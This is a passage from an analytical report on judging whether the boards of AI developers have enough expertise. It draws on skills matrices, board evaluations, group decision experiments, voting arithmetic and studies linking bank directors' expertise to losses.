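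It would be more informative to count how many non-executives score at least 1 in each field and how many score 3. In technology, two score at least 1 and one of them scores 3. In commerce, four score at least 1 and three of them score 3. Most people would see straight away that technology needed attention.

### How far to trust the ratings

The board passes the second rule only because of two cells, the researcher's 3 in technology and the general's 3 in security. If the assessors had given the general a 2, the board would have failed. Suppose each of these ratings has a one-in-five chance of being too high, independently of the other. Then, even if every other rating is correct, there is only a 64% chance that the board really meets the rule.

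Ratings are especially likely to be too high when directors rate themselves. Someone who knows little about security may not realise how much there is to know, and most people dislike giving themselves a zero. Directors also differ in modesty, so the researcher, who knows how much current safety tests can miss, might claim the same 2 in technology as an investor who has read a few articles about them.

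It would be safer for someone who knows the field to rate the directors after talking to each of them. At an AI developer, this person shouldn't be an employee, because an employee might hesitate to give the chief executive a low rating.

Vague labels make errors harder to find, because a broad enough claim is almost impossible to disprove. *Five ways boards can respond to investor expectations on AI*, by the accounting firm EY, reports that some investors said listing "technology" expertise in a skills matrix may no longer be specific enough. They want companies to give more detail in the matrix or in directors' biographies. For the safety researcher, a useful entry might be "led tests of language models for dangerous capabilities from 2023 to 2025". An outsider could check that entry and see when it was going out of date.

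Researchers who want to compare thousands of boards can't interview the directors, so they usually rely on biographies. MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes and rates companies' governance, had OpenAI's GPT-4 model read the biographies of 24,035 people who sat on the boards of companies in its main global index in March 2024. The model looked for three kinds of AI expertise:

- direct expertise in developing or applying AI, such as professional experience in machine learning or an advanced degree in computational linguistics
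- transferable expertise that would help someone understand AI, such as work in data science or an advanced degree in mathematics
- ancillary expertise in the risks and consequences of AI, such as work in data privacy or an advanced degree in intellectual property law

By GPT-4's estimate, 2.4% of the directors had direct expertise, compared with 3.8% who had expertise in risk management, the rarest skill that MSCI normally tracks. About one company in five had at least one direct expert, whereas 97% of boards had someone with financial expertise.

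Small errors matter a great deal when a skill is this rare. In a hypothetical sample of 10,000 directors, 200 are AI experts. A model that correctly classifies 90% of the experts, and wrongly classifies 1% of the other directors as experts, would count 278 experts. That total is not too far off, but 98 of the 278, more than a third, would not be experts. An estimate like MSCI's may therefore be a reasonable guide to how scarce AI expertise is across thousands of companies, but a poor way to tell whether a particular board has any.

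A newer model would probably misread fewer biographies, but its results would still depend on what companies choose to put in them. MSCI's definitions are also broad for a frontier AI developer. A director who earned a degree in computational linguistics in 1995 and then went into banking could count as a direct expert, and so could an engineer who built shopping recommendation systems and has never tested a model for dangerous capabilities.

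One MSCI result seems relevant to AI developers. Information technology companies had the most direct and transferable expertise, but they tied with mining, chemicals and other materials companies for the lowest share of boards with ancillary expertise. Technology companies' boards may therefore be weakest on the legal and social effects of what their companies sell. A matrix with several columns for technology and none for policy would not show this weakness.

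### Counts of AI experience on boards

EY's *7 questions boards should ask about 2026 proxy season* (2026) found that the proportion of S&P 500 companies reporting a director with AI experience had risen from 11% in 2022 to 37%, while the proportion among individual directors had risen from 1% to 5%. EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures 2025* (2025) found that 44% of companies mentioned AI when describing directors' qualifications, up from 26% a year earlier. The 44% and 37% figures measure different things, so the lower 2026 figure doesn't mean that AI expertise fell.

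Judging by the S&P 500 figures, many of these experts are probably the only one on their board. If boards average about 11 directors, 5% of directors is roughly one expert for every two companies. Only 37% of companies report having any, so those companies average about one and a half each. Many of them would probably fail a rule requiring two specialists.

A count doesn't show how much of the increase is real, because a company can add AI experience to its matrix by recruiting an expert, training a current director, or rewriting a biography. After ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, many directors who had once overseen a data project were probably tempted to call it AI experience. Researchers could estimate how much of the increase came from such relabeling by checking how many of the newly listed experts were already on their boards in 2022, and what their biographies said then.

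Even a perfect count of directors with AI experience would only measure who sits on boards. None of these surveys tested what the directors knew or looked at how they voted, so they can't show that boards with more AI experience oversee AI any better. EY itself cautions that effective oversight takes more than technical credentials.

### What a board evaluation can find

A skills matrix of the Centro board would probably have looked excellent, because its directors had the knowledge they needed. They failed to apply it, and finding that kind of problem requires looking at how the board works.

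In an internal evaluation, the chair or the company secretary typically sends the directors a questionnaire and then talks to each of them. This is cheap, and the people running it know the company well. Anonymous answers can also correct the skills matrix. If three of the seven directors disagree with the statement "I understand the safety evidence well enough to vote on a release", the company learns of a gap that those three might not have admitted under their own names. But the chair may be part of the problem, and directors may be reluctant to tell them so.

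In an external evaluation, an outside reviewer can interview directors and senior managers, read board papers and minutes, and watch meetings. The UK Corporate Governance Code recommends a formal review every year and regular reviews with outside help. Companies in the FTSE 350, the largest on the London market, should have a review with outside help at least every three years. Companies should name the reviewer, disclose any other connection the reviewer has with the company or its directors, and report the review's findings and what they have done in response. These recommendations apply on a "comply or explain" basis.

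An AI developer could release several generations of models and replace half its board in the three years between outside reviews. A yearly outside review of only safety and security decisions would cost less than a full yearly review and cover the subjects where a weak board could do the most damage.

Interviews are probably the most revealing part of a board evaluation. A reviewer could ask each director separately why the board approved the last model's release, what the strongest argument against it was, and who made that argument. If the directors can't remember any argument against the release, or all repeat the same sentence from management's paper, the board probably didn't examine the decision closely. If only the safety researcher on the board can explain the objection, the others may have voted without understanding it.

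Interviews can also assess personal qualities that don't fit easily into a matrix. The draft guidelines from ESMA and EBA list 16 useful skills for bank directors, including coping with stress, being persuasive and being "capable of standing firm". Respondents to the earlier consultation complained that some of these skills were hard to assess, and ESMA and EBA replied that assessors often use interviews or dedicated questionnaires. Because a director can seem firm in an interview without being firm in practice, the reviewer should ask colleagues for examples of when that director stood firm.

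Watching meetings gives more direct evidence. An observer can note how much of the meeting goes to management presentations, who asks questions, and whether the answers address them. But directors may behave better when they know someone is watching. Some respondents to the consultation objected to letting bank supervisors attend board meetings, arguing that their presence would distort the discussion. The authorities kept the power but said it was only one of the tools available.

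An observer could also miss an occasional problem. Suppose the chair cuts off a specialist's objection at one meeting in five. An observer who attends two meetings has a 36% chance of seeing this, and one who attends six has a 74% chance. Minutes cover every meeting and are written before the reviewer arrives, but they often leave out who said what, and "the board discussed the matter" could describe an hour of argument or almost no discussion. A good reviewer would use minutes, interviews and observation together, and look into any disagreement between them.

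A skills matrix also leaves out how much time directors spend on the job. EBA's 2015 data covered more than 4,100 non-executives at 682 banks and investment firms. On single boards, where executives and non-executives sit together, the median non-executive spent 24 days a year on the role, with 6 days at the tenth percentile and 80 at the ninetieth. The median was 26 days for committee members and 12 for non-members. These figures are old and reported by the firms themselves, but they show how much time commitment can vary between directors with identical ratings. A security specialist who spends six days a year on an AI developer's board will have trouble reading even the main safety reports.

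Sitting on too many boards makes this worse. MSCI found that directors with direct AI expertise were the least likely to hold too many directorships, while those with ancillary expertise in areas such as privacy law were the most likely. As more companies compete for the few direct experts, they may also end up on too many boards.

### What the EU review covers

Banks in the EU already have to combine the two approaches. Under the draft guidelines, significant banks reassess their boards' suitability at least once a year and other banks at least every two years, or sooner if something happens that might affect it. The reviewers consider 11 subjects. Some concern the board's membership, as a matrix does, and others concern how the board works, including whether information reaches it efficiently, how often directors attend meetings, how involved they are in them, and whether one person or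 a small group dominates decisions.

The European Banking Federation objects that so much detail could turn the review into "a formalistic compliance checklist". It has a point, because a board could answer each of the 11 questions with a reassuring sentence. But replacing the list with high-level principles, as the federation proposes, would make it easier to leave out uncomfortable subjects. Few boards would ask whether the chief executive dominates them if nobody required it. It would be better to keep the questions and require evidence for the answers, such as attendance records or examples of proposals that the non-executives changed.

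A more serious weakness is that the draft lets the executives decide whether to accept the recommendations that follow an assessment. The non-executives or the nomination committee report their findings and may recommend training, new members or replacements, and the executives must record their reasons for rejecting any recommendation. At an AI developer, the chief executive could therefore turn down a proposal to recruit a second safety specialist. Recording the reasons is a useful check, but the non-executives should make the decision themselves or refer it to whoever appoints the directors.

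### Whether evaluations change boards

There is little good evidence on whether evaluations improve boards. Reviewers usually report in confidence, and a company that publishes a summary has an incentive to describe a healthy board with only minor problems. Reviewers may also soften their findings in the hope of being hired again. Thompson and colleagues report that nominating committees are adding AI expertise to their evaluations and succession plans, but this doesn't show that boards have changed as a result.

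As with training, comparing companies that hire outside reviewers with companies that don't would be misleading. The UK's three-year cycle would allow a fairer comparison. Companies have their outside reviews in different years, so a researcher could compare each board in the year after a review with the same board in other years. Departures and new appointments would be easy to count from public documents. With access to board papers, the researcher could also check whether directors sent more proposals back to management. The timing wouldn't be completely random, because a company in trouble might delay a review or bring it forward, and replacing directors doesn't necessarily improve a board. But the results would be more convincing than anything a company reports about itself.

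An AI developer can check whether its own evaluations work without waiting for such a study. If a reviewer recommends that the three directors with a 0 in technology learn to read a safety report, the same reviewer could return a year later and ask them to interpret a new one. The company could also publish each recommendation with a deadline, except any that would help an attacker, and report the following year on whether it met the deadline. If a recommendation appeared two years in a row, the people who appoint the directors would have good reason to ask why.

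## Whether one director's knowledge reaches the rest of the board

A board can have a security specialist with the top rating in its skills matrix and still approve a release that it should have stopped based on what the specialist knew. That knowledge protects the company only if the specialist mentions the right fact, colleagues understand why it matters, and enough of them vote accordingly. Judging a board as a whole makes sense only if this usually happens. If it often doesn't, the case for requiring every director to know something about security is stronger.

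### Facts that only one person knows

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad and four neutral. B and C each had four good points, four bad and eight neutral, so A was the best choice.

In some groups, every member read everything about all three candidates. In the others, each of the four members read all four of candidate A's bad points but only two of A's eight good ones, and each got a different two. Together they knew everything, but most of them individually saw A as worse than a rival. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

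When every student had read all the information, 83% of the 18 groups chose A. When the researchers split the information among the students, only 18% of the 38 groups did, even though the students knew their colleagues might have facts they lacked. Discussion tended to strengthen first impressions. In the version that made B look best, 61% of the students preferred B before the discussion and 75% did afterwards.

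Seven groups chose the right candidate, A, despite the split information, and all seven included at least two members who favoured A from the start. Seven is a small number, but the result fits the earlier concern about boards with only one specialist.

A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod statistically summarized the results of 65 hidden-profile studies. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the same information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a later study that used the same kind of task.

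*‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) also reports that, in the meta-analysis, groups that brought out more of their members' unique information tended to make better decisions. The correlation was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with the share of discussion spent on unique information was 0.25. Getting each important fact mentioned at all may therefore matter more than discussing it at length.

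Longer meetings may not help one director's knowledge reach the rest of the board. Marginal Revolution's *What groups talk about* (2009) cites a meta-analysis of 72 studies and 4,795 groups, which found that groups tended to share less unique information when they talked more.

### Why the specialist's fact stays out

Part of the explanation is chance. If all six members of a group know a fact, any of them can bring it up, but a fact that only one member knows comes up only if that person mentions it. *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality* (Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons, 2005) describes an experiment in which groups of six mentioned 70% of the facts that everyone knew and 21% of the facts that only one member knew. If each member has a 21% chance of mentioning any fact they know, the chance that at least one of six mentions a shared fact is 1 − 0.79^6, or about 76%. That is close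 to the observed 70%, so specialist knowledge can go unmentioned even if nobody is timid and nobody dominates the meeting.

Social pressure also discourages members from sharing what only they know. Other members can't confirm a fact they are hearing for the first time, so they respond to it less warmly, and the person who raised it may not repeat it. According to the National Communication Association, members who mention what everyone already knows also seem more competent and have more influence.

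Even sharing every fact might not be enough, because people give more weight to evidence that supports the view they started with. Nicholson and colleagues cite an estimate that almost half of all groups would fail for this reason even if they shared everything.

Most of the facts that directors share come from management's papers, and directors probably form their first opinions by reading them. What a specialist learned in an earlier job isn't in those papers, and groups tend to leave facts that only one member knows out of their discussions.

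### How far boards resemble groups of students

The students in the 1985 experiment took part for course credit and had little reason to care about the result of an imaginary election. Directors have more at stake, and they have months or years to learn who knows what. Familiarity seems to help. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave small groups clues to a crime. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when each member had some clues that the others lacked.

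Abele and colleagues tested people much more like directors. They studied 25 groups of four to six senior executives on a leadership course, who had an hour to research four candidates to run a division of a company. The next day they met to rank the candidates. The executives had access to all of the roughly 400 facts but didn't have time to read them all, so they came to the meeting knowing different things. In an average group, the members had looked up 316 facts between them, of which 85 had been read by everyone and 44 by only one person.

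Like the students, the executives talked more about the facts that more of them had read, but apparently for a different reason. They discussed the kinds of facts that executives in general had chosen to look up, so they may have been concentrating on what mattered. That is more reassuring than the students' result. But once someone mentioned a fact, the group was more likely to repeat it if several members had already read it, and repeated facts were more likely to reach the written summary.

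Members whose knowledge overlapped most with their colleagues' also had more influence on the ranking. This puts specialist directors at a disadvantage, because a company recruits them for knowing what the others don't. Teaching the other directors the basics of security would increase the overlap, so a competence bar could make the specialist more persuasive even if the other directors never found a mistake themselves.

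The experiments differ from board meetings in two other ways. Researchers design a hidden profile so that the shared facts point to the wrong answer, and nobody knows how often that is true of board papers. If management's paper is right, a board that discusses nothing else will still decide well. What a board hears can also be harder to judge. Any student could understand a candidate's good points on first hearing them, but a director may be unable to tell whether a specialist's objection to a capability test is serious. The failure rates in these experiments are therefore a poor estimate of how often boards fail, though the tendency behind them probably exists on boards too.

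### Getting the fact into the discussion

Groups can do much better when members exchange facts before saying which option they prefer. In one experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 40% of groups that did this solved a hidden profile, compared with 7% of groups that began with their preferences. Other researchers improved decisions by telling members what each of them knew about, by making groups rank all the options, or by including someone who really disagreed. Making groups accountable to an outside audience did not improve their decisions.

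Assigning people to disagree has had mixed results. In one study, telling each member to argue for a different candidate brought out more facts but didn't improve the choice. In another, using a devil's advocate improved decisions but caused more personal friction. Nicholson and colleagues had some success asking groups to imagine that their decision had already failed and to explain why.

A board could easily adopt most of these methods. The chair could ask the specialists what they know about a proposed release before anyone, including the chief executive, gives an opinion. A board paper that opens with management's recommendation puts an opinion first. The company could also make the full test results available at the meeting, since Abele and colleagues cite evidence that people are more willing to mention a fact nobody else knows when the group can look it up. But even with the better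 order of discussion, 60% of the groups in the experiment chose wrongly.

### When a majority is as good as an expert

After the discussion, the board has to vote. The Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785, applies to a group choosing between a right answer and a wrong one. Suppose the members vote independently and each has the same chance of being right. If that chance is above 50%, a majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If that chance is below 50%, a majority is less likely to be right than a single member.

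For seven directors who are each right with probability *p*, the chance that at least four are right is:

35*p*⁴(1 − *p*)³ + 21*p*⁵(1 − *p*)² + 7*p*⁶(1 − *p*) + *p*⁷

The terms are the chances that exactly four, five, six and seven directors are right. If *p* is 65%, they add up to about 80%, so these seven directors do as well as a single expert who is right 80% of the time. If *p* is 55%, the total is only about 61%.

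A real board is more likely to contain one expert and several less knowledgeable directors, who can vote on their own judgment or follow the expert. The table compares the two for an expert who is right 80% of the time.

| How the seven directors decide | Other directors are right 55% of the time | Other directors are right 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No expert, all vote independently | 61% | 80% |
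| One expert and six others, all vote independently | 68% | 84% |
| One expert and six others, all follow the expert | 80% | 80% |

Deferring to the expert and voting independently work equally well when the other directors are right about 62% of the time. At 65%, the board does slightly better if they vote independently. At 55%, it does much better if they defer, because they would otherwise outvote the expert too often. The deference that worried the Debevoise lawyers would therefore help a badly informed board and slightly harm a better-informed one. A competence bar that raised the other directors from 55% to 65% would make independent voting the better method.

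Deferring to an expert works only if the directors know who the expert is and the expert is as good as they think. People may also find it hard to give a more able colleague's judgment the right weight. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes experiments on perception in which pairs benefited from deciding together when their abilities were similar, but did worse when their abilities were unequal.

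The arithmetic also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, although releasing a dangerous model is worse than delaying a safe one. Seven independent directors who are each right 65% of the time would approve a dangerous model 20% of the time by simple majority. If a release needed five votes, they would approve a dangerous model only 6% of the time, but they would also reject 47% of safe models. An AI developer might accept that many rejections if the board could vote again after further testing, but not if it had to abandon each rejected model.

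### When everyone reads the same briefing

Seven directors who have all read the same paper from management don't vote independently. Suppose that on some share *s* of decisions they all accept management's view, which is right 65% of the time, and that on the rest they judge for themselves and the majority is right 80% of the time. The board is then right with probability 0.65*s* + 0.80(1 − *s*). If the directors accept management's view half the time, the figure falls from 80% to about 73%. If they always accept it, the figure is 65%, and adding directors would not raise it.

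Directors can also reach the wrong decision together when none of them defers to another. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two pieces of incriminating evidence, and each also knows one piece of evidence for innocence that the others don't. Each sees two reasons to convict and one to acquit, and so votes guilty, although the group as a whole has three reasons to acquit.

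The same thing could happen on an AI developer's board if management's paper listed two reasons to release a model and three directors each knew a different reason to wait. A unanimous vote to release the model would be the wrong decision, even though the agreement would look reassuring.

A board can make its members more independent by giving them different sources. One director could talk to the people who tested the model, another could question the internal auditors, and a third could meet an outside evaluator. But each would then come to the meeting with facts the others lacked, which recreates the conditions for a hidden profile. Separate sources are useful only if the directors compare what they learned before they vote.

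### Whether variety can beat ability

Supporters of varied boards can cite *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), in which Lu Hong and Scott Page simulated problem solvers searching for the highest of 2,000 random numbers arranged in a circle. Each solver had its own rule for where to look next, such as 3, 7 and then 11 places ahead, and moved whenever it found a higher number. In a team, each solver started where the previous one had got stuck. Teams of ten solvers picked at random did slightly better on average than teams of the ten best solvers, because the best solvers had similar rules and tended to get stuck in the same places.

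Hong and Page also proved that, under certain conditions, a large enough team picked at random from a large enough pool will almost certainly beat a team of the best individuals. One condition is that no solver can always find the best answer alone. Another is that somebody in the pool can improve on any lesser answer where a solver might get stuck.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem is trivial because its assumptions practically contain its conclusion. The pool can include many copies of the same solver, so the team of "the best" may be one solver repeated, which gets stuck wherever a single copy would. Thompson also thought that the simulation showed only that randomness can be useful in a search, and that neither result justified conclusions about groups of people.

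The theorem seems a weak basis for choosing directors. Its most serious limitation for boards is that a solver in the model can immediately see when another has found a higher number. A director who hears a cryptographer's objection cannot be sure it is right, so the model leaves out the main difficulty with relying on specialists.

### How many experts banks have

Data from large euro-area banks bear on how many specialists a board needs. In ECB Banking Supervision's *Annual report on the outcome of the SREP IT Risk Questionnaire*, which draws on answers from more than 100 of these banks, those with more IT experts on their boards reported fewer successful cyberattacks and less downtime of critical systems in 2018. FinTech Futures' *Banks with IT-savvy board are hit less by cyberattacks and downtime* gives figures for that year, and ECB Banking Supervision's *Annual report on the outcome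 of the 2020 SREP IT Risk Questionnaire* (2021) adds a comparison for 2019, when 30 banks had at least three such experts.

| | Two or fewer IT experts on the board | Three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Successful cyberattacks at the worst-hit banks, 2018 | 50 to 90 | 15 or fewer |
| Average critical downtime, 2018 | 3 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Longest critical downtime at any bank, 2018 | 22 hours | 6.5 hours |
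| Share of IT spending that went on security, 2019 | 4.3% | 8.7% |
| Average time to detect a cyberattack, 2019 | 14 hours | 3 hours |

These gaps are large, but a few unusual banks may account for much of them. If about 30 of the roughly 110 banks also had three experts in 2018, the worst-hit bank had a more than 70% chance of falling in the other group by luck alone.

The detection times have a similar problem. In 2019, one bank took an average of 504 hours to detect an attack, and two others took 182 and 127 hours. These banks must all have had fewer than three experts, because any one of them would have pushed the average for the 30 banks with three or more experts above 3 hours. If the group with fewer experts contained about 80 banks, removing these three would cut its average from 14 hours to about 4.

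Bank size and type also complicate the comparison. Large banks have more systems that can fail, and in 2019 the biggest global banks reported the most total downtime, while custodians and asset managers reported the most per critical system. The published averages do not adjust for these differences. Banks that take security seriously may also spend more on it and recruit more experts, so the experts may not have caused the better results.

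The banks also supplied the figures themselves, and ECB Banking Supervision found their assessments of their own IT governance overly optimistic. But banks with more experts rated themselves worse on technology risks and controls, so they don't seem to have been exaggerating their strengths. Their directors may have understood the weaknesses better, or their risks and controls may actually have been worse.

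The ECB's later policy expects only one non-executive director with this expertise. The ECB's figures can't show whether one is enough, because they group together banks with zero, one or two experts.

### Digitally savvy boards

MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (MIT CISR) also uses a threshold of three. Its researchers call directors digitally savvy if they understand, from experience and education, how new technologies will affect business over the next decade. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *It Pays to Have a Digitally Savvy Board*, they identified such directors by searching for keywords that suggested this understanding in sources that included the biographies of 40,000 directors.

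Relihan reports in *The one thing missing from your board of directors* that 295 of the 1,233 large companies in the 2019 study had at least three digitally savvy directors. Those companies had 38% higher revenue growth, 17% higher profit margins and 34% higher return on assets than the others.

Companies with one or two digitally savvy directors did no better financially than companies with none. In Woerner's *Digitally Savvy Boards*, a board chair recalls that when the board had two such directors, "they talked mostly to each other", but with three, digital subjects came up in every board conversation. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the finding that groups repeat what several members already know.

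When the researchers repeated the analysis in 2024, 72% of boards passed the original test, and passing it no longer had a statistically significant link with performance. They then revised the list of words to cover AI and other newer technologies. By the revised list, 26% of 2,788 companies had at least three directors who qualified. These companies' return on equity (profit as a share of what shareholders have invested) averaged 10.9 percentage points above their industry's average, while the other companies' averaged 3.8 points below.

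*AI-Savvy Boards Drive Superior Performance*, by Weill, Woerner and Banner, presents these results, but "drive" is too strong a word. The companies with AI-savvy boards were much larger, with market values averaging $15.5 billion above their industry's average, while the others averaged $5.4 billion below. The data on directors and on performance cover the same period, from 2021 to early 2024, so profitable companies may have found it easier to attract directors who knew about AI. The researchers also changed the word list after the old one stopped predicting performance, so a test of the new list on later years would be more convincing.

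A threshold of three also favours large boards, which large companies tend to have. If one director in ten has the relevant experience and companies pick directors at random, a board of seven has a 3% chance of including at least three such people, and a board of 12 has an 11% chance. The ECB's comparison could have the same bias.

Even if AI-savvy directors raised profits, this would not show that they made their companies safer. An AI developer's board could increase profits for several years by approving releases that a more careful board would have delayed.

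A better study would follow the same boards as experts joined and left. ECB Banking Supervision collects its questionnaire every year, so it could check whether banks that appoint a second or third expert go on to detect attacks faster than similar banks that appoint none. It would also need to record what those experts were in a position to do. MSCI's *Enhancing AI Governance* is useful here because it considers whether expert directors are independent and motivated, have enough time, and hold a formal role on the board that lets them share what they know.

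## What expert directors have done for company results and risk

The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 was a more severe test of expert directors than the ECB's and MIT's comparisons. Some banks lost far more than others, and researchers who later examined their boards reached opposite conclusions about whether experts had helped.

### Losses at German banks

Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, collected the biographies of 593 members of the supervisory boards that oversee the executives at the 29 largest German banks. They scored each member on 14 yes-or-no questions, three on education, six on finance and five on management. The finance questions included whether the member had ever worked in a bank, and whether they had traded or invested in the US, where the crisis began. A board's score was the average of its members' scores.

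Hau and Thum compared these scores with losses from the start of 2007 to September 2008 at the 25 banks with usable figures. Finance experience had a statistically significant link with losses, but education and management experience did not. They estimated that losses relative to assets were 46% lower at banks whose boards scored one standard deviation higher on finance experience. That figure treats a difference in logarithms as a percentage, and the exact conversion is about 37%.

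Much of the contrast was between private and state-owned banks. Among board members representing the owners, 37% at private banks had worked in a bank, compared with 14% at state-owned banks, where politicians and officials held many of the seats. For experience in US financial markets, the figures were 21% and 3%. Relative to their size, the state-owned banks lost about three times as much as the private ones.

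It is hard to tell whether incompetent boards caused the losses, because a chief executive who wants to take big risks may prefer directors who won't notice. Board incompetence could then be a result of risky management. Hau and Thum therefore predicted each board's competence from state ownership and the share of political appointees, neither of which a chief executive controls, and found that lower predicted competence was still linked to larger losses. But this method works only if state ownership affected losses solely through the board's competence, and some observers thought the state-owned banks had no viable business and took risks to make up for it. Hau and Thum reply that weak boards could have caused that problem too, by choosing weak executives.

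Hau and Thum's result can't show whether to test directors individually or collectively. The even and concentrated boards described earlier have the same average rating in every field, so they would count as equally competent in a study that uses averages. Hau and Thum accept that a board's quality may not equal the average skill of its members, but they had too few banks to test anything more complicated.

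Germany then changed its law. Since 2009, it has required a bank's supervisory board to have the necessary knowledge, skills and experience "as a whole", and each member to understand the bank's business well enough to judge its risks. Hau, Radach and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, repeated the survey in 2023 at the 17 banks that remained. Most boards had improved slightly, but the ranking of the banks had changed little, and the public banks were still far behind. The individual and collective tests had little effect because BaFin, the German supervisor, had rejected very few candidates since 2010. Hau and colleagues attribute this to the vague standard of expertise, which gives BaFin little real power to reject anyone.

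The 2024 paper also lists more than a dozen later studies from other countries. Most link competent boards to better results, though a few found no clear effect, and in China directors' education was associated with lower profits. Many of these studies measure success by profits, which can be high while a bank is taking dangerous risks.

### When experts take more risk

The list omits an important study that found the opposite. In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and performed worse during it.

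The 2010 draft *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking and Performance?* covered between 193 and 322 US financial institutions a year from 2003 to 2008, each with more than $1 billion in assets. It defined an expert as anyone who worked in a financial institution, held a finance job at another kind of company, taught a subject such as finance or accounting, or invested professionally. By this broad definition, experts made up 22% of independent directors in 2003 and 27% in 2008. About a quarter of the institutions had none.

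The average bank's shares lost 40% from January 2007 to December 2008. Shares lost about five percentage points more at banks where the proportion of experts was one standard deviation higher. Once the researchers accounted for each bank's loans and funding, this difference was no longer statistically significant across the whole sample, but it remained significant among the larger half of banks. The estimates imply that a large bank with eight independent directors would have returned 9 to 12 percentage points less if two more of them had been experts.

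Banks with more experts had more volatile share prices before the crisis, and the larger ones held less capital to absorb losses. They did not lend more against property. Their shares did better in 2006, although the difference was not statistically significant among the larger banks.

Banks inclined to take risks may recruit financiers, which is the main reason to doubt a causal reading. Minton and colleagues found no evidence that powerful chief executives had picked experts to approve their plans, but they had nothing comparable to Hau and Thum's use of state ownership to address this problem. They acknowledge in their draft that the riskiest banks might have done even worse without their experts.

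In a 2011 summary of the study, Minton and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Experts may be more comfortable with complex investments, or they may understand that taking risks can benefit shareholders at other people's expense. Suppose a bank has $100 million to invest and owes $95 million to depositors, whose money a public insurer guarantees.

| | Safe investment | Risky investment |
|---|---|---|
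| Value afterwards | $100 million for certain | $115 million or $80 million, with equal chances |
| Shareholders receive, on average | $5 million | $10 million |
| Insurer pays, on average | Nothing | $7.5 million |

The risky investment is worse overall, because its average value is only $97.5 million. But it doubles what the shareholders can expect, since they keep all of the gain while the insurer bears most of the loss. A director who understood this could vote for it and believe, with some justification, that doing so was their duty to the shareholders, while one who didn't might have refused out of caution. More expertise would then have helped the board serve shareholders while increasing the danger to everyone else.

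Hau and Thum considered the same incentive but thought it mattered less than weak oversight. Both studies may be right. Replacing a politician who has never worked in finance with a banker could prevent blunders, while adding a third investor to a board that already understands its risks could encourage the board to take more.

The type of expert may matter too. Fernandes and Fich (2009) studied 398 US banks and found that those whose outside directors had more financial experience had better share returns in the crisis, failed less often and received less bailout money. According to Minton and colleagues, that study measured experience in years of banking. In Minton and colleagues' own study, only 12% of the experts were commercial bankers, and most came from other financial firms or the finance departments of non-financial companies. Hau and colleagues report that a 2023 version of the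 Fernandes and Fich study separated internal experience, apparently gained on the bank's own board, from experience gained elsewhere, and found a clear benefit only for internal experience.

### When directors have skills in common

A collective test rewards boards for covering many subjects. But *Director skill sets* (Adams, Akyol and Verwijmeren, 2018) found that companies whose boards covered more subjects were worth slightly less. Since 2010, US companies have had to tell shareholders why they chose each director. The researchers searched these explanations for words indicating any of 20 skills, such as legal, international or risk management skills. They studied 1,031 companies from 2010 to 2013, excluding financial companies and utilities.

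The typical board had ten of the 20 skills. The researchers measured company results by Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the accounting value of its assets. After they allowed for size, industry and other differences, companies whose boards had about three more skills had a Tobin's Q about 2.4% lower.

Struggling companies may look for directors with new skills, so poor results could cause the variety of skills. To rule this out, the researchers used two factors that should affect a board's skills but not, in their view, the company's results: how much time the company had between the new rule and its first report under it, and whether its headquarters were within 70 miles of a major airport, which makes it easier to recruit directors from far away. This method implied that three more skills would cut Tobin's Q by 32%. The researchers consider that figure much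 too large and treat only its direction as informative. Even the direction is open to doubt, because companies near big airports may differ in other ways that affect their value.

In The Conversation's *Greater skills diversity on boards might actually be worse for business*, the researchers suggest that directors who share skills communicate better. They tested this with an index equal to 1 − Σ*p*², where *p* is each skill's share of all the skills listed for the directors. Boards with skills concentrated in a few subjects score low, and companies with lower scores generally had a higher Tobin's Q.

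However, the index is a poor measure of whether directors can understand one another. If a rating of at least 1 counts as having a skill, each of the four fields makes up a quarter of the skills on both the even board and the concentrated one, so both score 1 − 4 × 0.25², or 0.75. But everyone on the even board can discuss every field, while each director on the concentrated board shares a field with only one colleague.

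Departures provide a more direct test. When the only director with a particular skill left, the company's shares did about one percentage point better over the surrounding five days than when other directors left. The sample included just 343 departures, and the difference was only weakly significant. But it suggests that investors saw little value in a skill that no other director had.

These results suggest that adding expertise in another subject may not improve a board, since each new specialist also brings a subject that most colleagues can't discuss. But an AI developer would still have good reason to appoint a security specialist, because a director who could prevent the theft of a dangerous model would be worth a 2.4% lower valuation.

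Beyond the MIT results described earlier, evidence on directors with AI expertise is hard to gather because few boards had such directors until recently. *Collision in the boardroom* (2026), a related study of technology companies in *Strategic Management Journal*, examines directors with entrepreneurial skills. Its central idea is that a director's influence depends on colleagues' skills and on committee assignments, whereas most research has looked at one skill at a time. That might help explain why studies that count experts disagree so much. But the study is about how directors affect corporate entrepreneurship, and a board that is good at encouraging new ventures may not be good at preventing accidents.

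### HBOS

Official reports on failed banks offer a different kind of evidence, because investigators can find out what directors heard and how they responded. HBOS, a British bank formed by a merger in 2001, had lent heavily against commercial property and depended on borrowing from financial markets. On 1 October 2008, as that borrowing dried up, the bank had to ask the Bank of England for emergency support.

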